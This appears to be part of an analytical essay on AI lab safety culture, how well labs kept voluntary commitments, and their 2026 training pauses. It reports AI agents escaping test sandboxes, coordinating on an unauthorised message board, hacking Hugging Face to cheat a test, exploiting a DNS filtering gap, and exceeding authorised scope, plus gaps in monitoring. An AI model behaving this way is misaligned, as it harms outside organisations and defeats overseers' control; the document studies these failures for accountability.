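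AI labs also differ from aircraft carriers, whose crews repeat familiar operations thousands of times and have no rivals trying to launch aircraft first. Labs test models whose abilities nobody has seen before. The theories still help in deciding what to look for. If deviance has become normal at a lab, there should be evidence that staff noticed an anomaly and judged it acceptable, and that this judgement made the next anomaly easier to accept.

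### The 20% promise

OpenAI promised its superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources also said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, or whether the team would receive it evenly over four years.

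Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the wording would have let safety research's share of the company's computing power shrink without anyone announcing a change. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and set aside 20 of them. If its total doubled every year, it would have 800 units three years later, and the same 20 units would be only 2.5% of the total.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made its research harder and harder to do. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved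 the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply.

Rasmussen's model fits this story better than Vaughan's. Chips were scarce after ChatGPT's success, and refusing a request for chips for safety research had no immediate effect that customers could see, while a shortage of chips for the product did. Over many such refusals, work would move away from the commercial boundary without anyone deciding to abandon alignment. But the leaders may have made that decision without announcing it. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team received. The reported shortfall comes from unnamed people, though Leike's public complaint about computing power supports their account.

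Two years later, in August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded another safety team, its preparedness team, at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Next Web's story had first appeared without OpenAI's response. The Financial Times did not withdraw its account.

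Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Part of the dispute is about whether this still counts as a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, which is how structural secrecy starts. But specialists who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner, and Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still compare risks across subjects. The change cannot have caused the escape of OpenAI's agents that month, because it came afterwards. Whether it makes the next warning easier to miss depends on how much these people tell each other, which nobody outside the company can see.

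### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been running the agents in sandboxes, computers isolated from the rest of the network, to measure how well they could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to customers, also took part.

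The agents had started misbehaving two months earlier. On 12 May, one of them left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the store became an unauthorised message board. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
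| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software store | OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
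| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data.

The second row makes the third more troubling. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, yet eight days later its existence was still not apparent to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI did not need better detection to learn about the board, because some of its staff had known about it for more than a month.

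Better monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI already used automated systems to read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It also ran the tests without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that this was intentional because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a sound reason for letting a model attempt dangerous tasks, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching the attempts.

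OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably broadly right, but OpenAI was looking back at an attack it had already studied, and it had tuned monitors for its review to recognise the behaviour that occurred. The systems available in early July might have done less well.

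OpenAI also found faults in how it had built the test and trained the model. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and took greater risks as they kept trying. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI measured this increase only after the attack.

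The company concluded that its weak handling of early signs had contributed to the incident. Its summary says that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but the longer technical report, published the same day, says only that they could have.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a separate investigation that day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. Many wrongly assumed that a correct answer obtained by cheating would not count, so they kept attacking, which did not improve their scores.

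The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They looked mostly at the week beginning 7 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They can therefore tell us a lot about how the agents behaved, but very little about why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

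### Drift, haste or surprise

The decision of 27 June looks most like the shuttle reviews. Responders saw agents doing something they were not meant to do, investigated, and let the test continue. The repairs of early July also resemble the engineers' response to the first damaged O-ring. OpenAI fixed the technical weaknesses it found and restarted the tests without understanding what it meant that agents were working together. The agents found another way out the next day.

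But NASA's engineers measured the damage to the seals, wrote down why it was acceptable and defended that conclusion in formal reviews over several years. OpenAI's warnings came within about two months, and there is no public sign that anybody revised the standard for acceptable behaviour. The staff on call in June may have seen so much odd behaviour from agents that it no longer alarmed them, which would be normalisation. Or they may have trusted the sandbox to hold, or lacked the authority to stop an important test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

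The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, as DT Next carried the story, says executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster" in improving its practices.

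The newspaper saw the messages, so this account doesn't rest on memory alone. Rasmussen's model would predict what it describes, because far more people notice a late release than a missing monitor. The release schedule can't be the whole explanation, however, because the AI model that did most of the damage was never going to be sold. Staff at OpenAI may have tested it carelessly because it was only for research, or because they used the same hurried routine for everything.

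Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, The Next Web reports. This is believable because the agents exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of AI agents acting together offensively without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. If several companies with different managers made similar mistakes, a faulty culture at one of them is unlikely to be the only cause.

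Surprise explains the weak sandbox better than it explains the later decisions. By the end of May, one team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had seized control of an internal system. Anyone who knew both facts would have had little reason to be surprised on 8 July. Structural secrecy is the best-supported part of Vaughan's theory here, since OpenAI admits that what one team saw was not apparent to the leaders in charge. Haste probably helps explain why the warnings about monitoring changed nothing. The case for normalisation depends mainly on one decision in June, which is not enough to establish it.

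David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, wrote in The Atlantic after leaving that the company's approach to safety was to fix problems only after they appeared. The quick repair and restart in July fit that description. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes his proposal that labs learn from specialists in nuclear engineering and aviation, where a single error should not be enough to cause a disaster. Labs would need time to adapt those specialists' methods, because people in those fields learned much of what they know from accidents with machines that behaved fairly predictably.

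OpenAI has since adopted at least one rule that the Columbia investigators might have approved of. Severe alerts now go to on-call staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff now have to make a case for continuing, whereas in June the test kept running unless somebody made a case for stopping it. OpenAI also paused some training that summer and promised clearer rules about who must be told about a problem and who can approve a restart.

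Such a rule works only if staff are willing to use it when the alarm may turn out to be false and the delay will annoy their colleagues. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called this a pretext for punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot publish. But whatever the reason for the firings, an employee deciding whether to stop an expensive test will remember them.

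## How well the commitments have been kept

Outsiders can compare what companies promised with what they have published, though they cannot watch a lab decide whether to stop a test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made this comparison for 16 companies: the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. On average, the companies had published evidence of keeping 53% of what they promised.

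### Scoring the White House promises

The White House described the commitments in three pages and set no test for whether a company had kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the original wording. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each item that its documents showed it had fulfilled.

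Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The whole team then discussed the other 117 combinations until it agreed on a score for each. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments and doubts about how they applied to a particular company.

Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by keeping them in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs. Each promise was worth one point. OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67%, because it had described a secure research environment and a system for controlling access but had not documented an insider threat programme. Those two points counted towards its total of 25 out of 30.

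That total, 83.3%, was the highest of any company. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The leading labs had more staff to write such documents, and the commitments suited them better. Some of the other companies mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

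Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Their average was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir received no points or full marks, since the paper reports both. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses (35%). They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%.

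Some companies claimed to have done more than the researchers gave them credit for. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the rubric gives points only for sharing non-public information. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which did not clearly cover its AI systems. The researchers' reading seems right in both cases, though the White House commitments were vague enough for the companies to believe their own. Anthropic made checking easier with a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it says it took to meet them.

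### Missing frameworks and late reports

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because it specified a document and a deadline. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, at least two of the sixteen signatories had still not published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at the French company Mistral or the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its former name, Zhipu. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

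Five other signatories in the index (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had published frameworks. The index does not cover the remaining nine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Because that count includes updates, it can't show how many signatories met the deadline.

After receiving a failing grade, Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to use (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It said that customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. These are real advantages of open models, but they don't explain the missing framework. A company cannot take back weights it has published, so it has more reason to decide beforehand which abilities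 would be too dangerous to release.

Companies have also promised to report on individual models. Wang and colleagues found that only five of the 16 White House signatories had published safety evaluations of their flagship models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They credited a company if its report was public by the end of 2024, even if it had released the model months earlier. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically measures this delay, so neither assessment shows how often companies release a model before reporting on its safety.

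OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The White House commitments concerned testing before public release, so OpenAI could keep them while its own staff used a model that outsiders had not finished testing. No other company in the index disclosed how its outside tests related to internal deployment.

### Grades for the frameworks and the companies

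The index grades nine companies in six areas, including current harms, governance and preparation for extreme risks. The institute collected company documents, research, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best.

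The experts judged the safety frameworks using criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce the risks, and who is responsible. SaferAI also publishes its own ratings, but the grades below come from the institute's panel. Their numerical equivalents run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

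| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
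| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | No |

The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and liked its provisions for outside review. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. xAI had published thresholds but no procedure connecting them to release decisions, so the thresholds did not really bind it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but avoided an F in that category, partly because they had safety teams and had signed relevant commitments. It seems odd to give Z.ai credit for signing a promise it then failed to keep.

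The panel's harshest complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. The complaint is more accurate for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which had added an escape clause but kept a rule to halt development at the Critical level. A company that weakens its framework also weakens its Seoul promise without openly breaking it, because that promise depends on limits the company sets itself.

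The changes since winter are mostly small. OpenAI's score was 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report prints its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. xAI was 0.05 short of a D-, but it fell from fourth place to seventh. It had not answered the questionnaire, for the first time since the index began, and the reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people, including minors. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes in grades.

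Over a longer period, the leading labs' grades have improved. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore raised their grades by at least part of a letter while loosening some of their commitments. They could do this because a company's framework is only one of the six areas graded, and it can earn marks in the others by testing and publishing more.

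The experts' views matter more here than in the White House study because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. It averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Axios notes that several of the experts are prominent critics who worry about advanced AI. Their grades may still be right, but a panel with other views might have graded more generously.

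Judgements of quality are harder for others to check than yes-or-no scores. Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no items and published a reason for every point, but such items can't distinguish an excellent test from a barely adequate one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, including the labs' voluntary commitments, but the ratings are one researcher's judgement. Rost warns that other people could reasonably disagree about borderline ratings, and sets out the criteria and evidence so that they can identify where they disagree.

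### What the scores miss

In the White House study, a company scored zero if the researchers found no public evidence that it had acted, even if it had acted privately. This matters most for weight security, because a company that explains its defences in detail may help thieves get past them. Some of the companies with zeros may protect their weights well. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all disclosed something useful about their security, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse a company that discloses nothing.

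The Future of Life Institute does not grade how well companies secure their model weights, because they disclose so little about it. Its questionnaire can reveal facts that public documents omit. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. But the institute cannot check the answers, and it also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

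Even an accurate report can leave out what its writers think. OpenAI publishes safety reports with its major launches, and these reports help its scores. David Robinson, who criticised the company's approach to safety after leaving, had led the writing of them, according to his own account in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi).

Keeping a promise to test also doesn't guarantee that the tests work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities. A company that runs and publishes every test it promised would get full marks for reporting even if those tests missed dangerous abilities.

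Some promises are so vague that almost any effort would satisfy them. The White House signatories agreed to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They chose to reward useful steps and ignore contradictory ones, which made the scoring consistent but generous. All 16 companies also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety just for belonging to a consortium run by the US government.

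Companies can also score well on a commitment that has never applied to them. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet the study counted them as keeping the commitment to mark such content. The average score was 84% among the eight that did make them, compared with 92% for all 16.

The same problem is much more serious for a conditional pause that no model has yet triggered, because the index scores can only reflect what a company has written in its framework. The White House commitments did not include a pause, so OpenAI's 83.3% is no evidence of whether the company would accept one. Both assessments ended before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the pauses that followed.

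### Which promises companies keep

Companies have best kept the promises that help them sell their products or that they can keep by joining a group. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only five had reported safety evaluations. The same White House commitment covers both kinds of report, and the public can see both equally easily, but safety evaluations take work and may reveal something embarrassing. Some of the other 11 companies may have had little to test, but they included Microsoft and Nvidia.

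Information sharing shows a similar gap. Every company had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models directly, which requires much more of a company.

Precise wording seems to matter less. Offering a bounty for reports of flaws is a clear and fairly cheap promise, and companies have good reason to advertise the reward to people who might claim it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Among the vague promises, 12 companies got the point for advancing safety research, but only Google and Inflection got it for empowering their trust and safety teams. Clear wording makes a broken promise easier to spot, as with the Seoul frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai faced few consequences for breaking theirs beyond some bad publicity.

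It is harder to tell whether companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check, because these assessments mostly count what outsiders can see. Security for model weights is both expensive and hidden, so its low score could reflect neglect, secrecy or both. Cost is the more convincing explanation where two promises are equally visible, as with the reports on capabilities and safety, but neither assessment measured what it cost companies to keep their promises.

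## What happened when labs held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted or postponed work on their most capable models. Those decisions are better evidence of self-restraint than a scorecard, which can count documents but can't show whether a lab will stop work it badly wants to continue.

Labs usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from vast amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. RL can be the riskier stage for the lab, because the model may be able to run code and use tools during this stage.

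| Case and length | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | What outsiders could check | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause, two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | RL on its latest models intended for release | Other research; products | OpenAI's own account | "Great cost", no figure |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met them; other models | The release date, 3 September | RL computing for Astra fell 59% in a week |
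| OpenAI's September pause, 11 days | A model reached the internet without permission | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Products | OpenAI's own account | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, no end date | The model exceeded its authority in tests | The release planned for October | Sales of existing models | Whether the model went on sale | No figure |
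| Anthropic's summer pause, several weeks | Came after its models breached outside organisations in tests | Outside cyber tests; riskier RL environments | Other training; products | Anthropic's own account | No figure |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Research; existing products | Anthropic's own account | No figure |
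| Anthropic's waiting rule, 14 days per model | Concern about AI that improves itself | A new model's work on its successors | Safety work; older models' research | Anthropic's own account | No figure |

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It shut down the service in which models ran code during training, and in its research clusters it stopped its best models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited service fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it did not give the dates of the pause. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point while it tested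 its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI openly said in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research or all training.

New monitoring continued after the pause. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The 20% overhead that OpenAI reported is a share of the monitored inference (running models, not training them), so it is much less than a fifth of the company's total computing power. But the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does, so over a year it may use more computing power than OpenAI gave up in the two-week pause.

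### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards during development, but it still paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* quotes Altman as writing that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", though "hopefully not too long".

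On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how expert testers had tried it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, Astra escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer after the browser opened a web file. In the operating system test, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

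OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company had already been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, and it restricted access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Its framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself judged that they were.

Astra was a valuable model to hold back, even briefly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might mark the arrival of AGI. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. The company would have needed some of that time to finish and test the model anyway, so the framework probably delayed the release by less than 27 days.

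### Computing power moves elsewhere

OpenAI later published measurements of what its restrictions did in *Research acceleration* (2026). In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that OpenAI more than halved the computing power for RL on its most dangerous model, while the total for the RL work it analysed fell by about 2%. If that total was 100 units before the restrictions, Astra-class models must have used about 25 and other models about 75. Afterwards, Astra-class models used about 10 and the others about 88, for a total of about 98.

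After the shutdown on 20 July, the computing power used for RL dropped sharply, because training depended on the service that OpenAI had closed and teams had to rebuild their work around the new restrictions. In August, by contrast, researchers could run something else. OpenAI says the August pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers told it the same thing. The figures cover only one week and one kind of work, and nobody outside the company has checked them, but a company trying to exaggerate its sacrifice would probably not have published them.

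If OpenAI paused to keep a model with strong hacking abilities out of badly protected systems, using the spare chips for other models did not undermine that aim. If the purpose was to slow AI progress until safety research caught up, a 2% reduction did almost nothing. The substitution also meant that the restrictions required little sacrifice, which made them easier to keep. OpenAI's behaviour in August is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if a rule left its chips idle.

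### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause began with a much smaller incident than the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion.

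So the monitoring that OpenAI introduced over the summer worked, but the response was slow. Either this alert did not count as severe, or OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing after severe alerts didn't work as intended.

OpenAI stopped RL training and internal inference on its frontier models. The versions customers use run in separate environments and stayed available. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and gave them code and hints. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate that the isolation should have prevented, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

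One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore produced repairs that also protect people who have nothing to do with OpenAI, which makes it hard to dismiss as being only for show.

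Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than having found no route at all. It also accepted that future models might discover other gaps.

No outsider confirmed that it was safe to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

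OpenAI also held back a finished product that autumn. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a real loss, but it is weaker evidence of restraint because OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. A business would not want to buy an agent that acts without permission.

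### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had interrupted some of its work over the summer, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and like OpenAI, it tightened its procedures after something had gone wrong.

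Anthropic had also limited the release of a model called Mythos earlier in the year. A limited release can keep dangerous abilities away from most people, but a lab gives up less than it would in a pause. It can still train the model's successor, use the model for its own research and charge the customers it has chosen.

The delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November was different because Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay let Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how many of the issues were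 serious.

Anthropic took two other steps that attracted less attention. It postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. The pause has no fixed end and could become the most expensive step of all, since most of Anthropic's recent revenue has come from models less than six months old.

Amodei does not see any of this as a step towards pausing AI development, which he still considers infeasible and undesirable. He writes, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He calls the six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

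Anthropic also adopted a rule about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. A newly trained model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before working on future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Anthropic, reports that safety work is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows a process that might otherwise feed on itself and gives people time to study the new model.

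The wait probably slows Anthropic's research very little. Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during those two weeks, so it loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. If the new model made research 20% faster, for example, a 14-day wait would lose Anthropic 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of research at the old speed. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lose it 12 to 18 days. Global News takes the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's own rule as a sign of the pressure that investors and rivals put on labs. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

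Even a short wait is useful if staff learn something from the new model in that time and can act on it. A 14-day wait that ends automatically, whatever the tests find, would only postpone the danger. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. It can be hard to classify research as safety work, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

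### Rivals and investors

Rivals did not wait for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer on 10 August, the Hindustan Times reported, three days after OpenAI restricted work on Astra. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

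Google was even busier. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon and said it ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A lab that stopped for a few weeks that autumn would have seen competitors release products in the meantime, but Google had probably planned its releases long before, so they don't prove that it took advantage of anybody's pause.

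NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It did not quantify that cost. Astra was already on sale by then, and an 11-day interruption to training would have affected later models more than current sales.

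The complaint is fair, but OpenAI's rivals had the same trouble with OpenAI. The company restarted on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so anyone relying on its public statements would have thought for three weeks that the pause was still going on. A lab that had stopped in sympathy would have stopped for too long, and one that already distrusted OpenAI would have had another reason not to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can hold back together only if each soon finds out what the other is doing.

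Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reports. The week before, they had fallen below the offer price of $83. The rise is evidence against the view that shareholders immediately punish a lab for slowing down.

But one day's trading doesn't show that investors liked the delay, especially since the share price had been swinging widely in its first two weeks. Amodei also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and investors may have liked that more. They may also have taken his warnings about self-improving AI to mean that the company's technology was more valuable than they had thought. The delay will not reduce sales until the next model arrives late, and by then investors will know whether Google or OpenAI has moved ahead.

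### How much of this can anyone check?

Every account of when work stopped and restarted comes from the company concerned. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether it would have begun pretraining in November. Large training runs are also delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or software faults, and a company could later describe such a delay as caution.

Three facts give some reason to believe the companies' claims that they paused. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if Amodei misled them about its next product. METR has had unusual access to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices since the autumn, so it might expose a false date, and Anthropic wants its good opinion. OpenAI published details that embarrassed it, including the failed automatic stop and the chips that moved to other models. These facts don't establish how long the work would have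 taken without the pauses, which we would need to know to measure the sacrifice.

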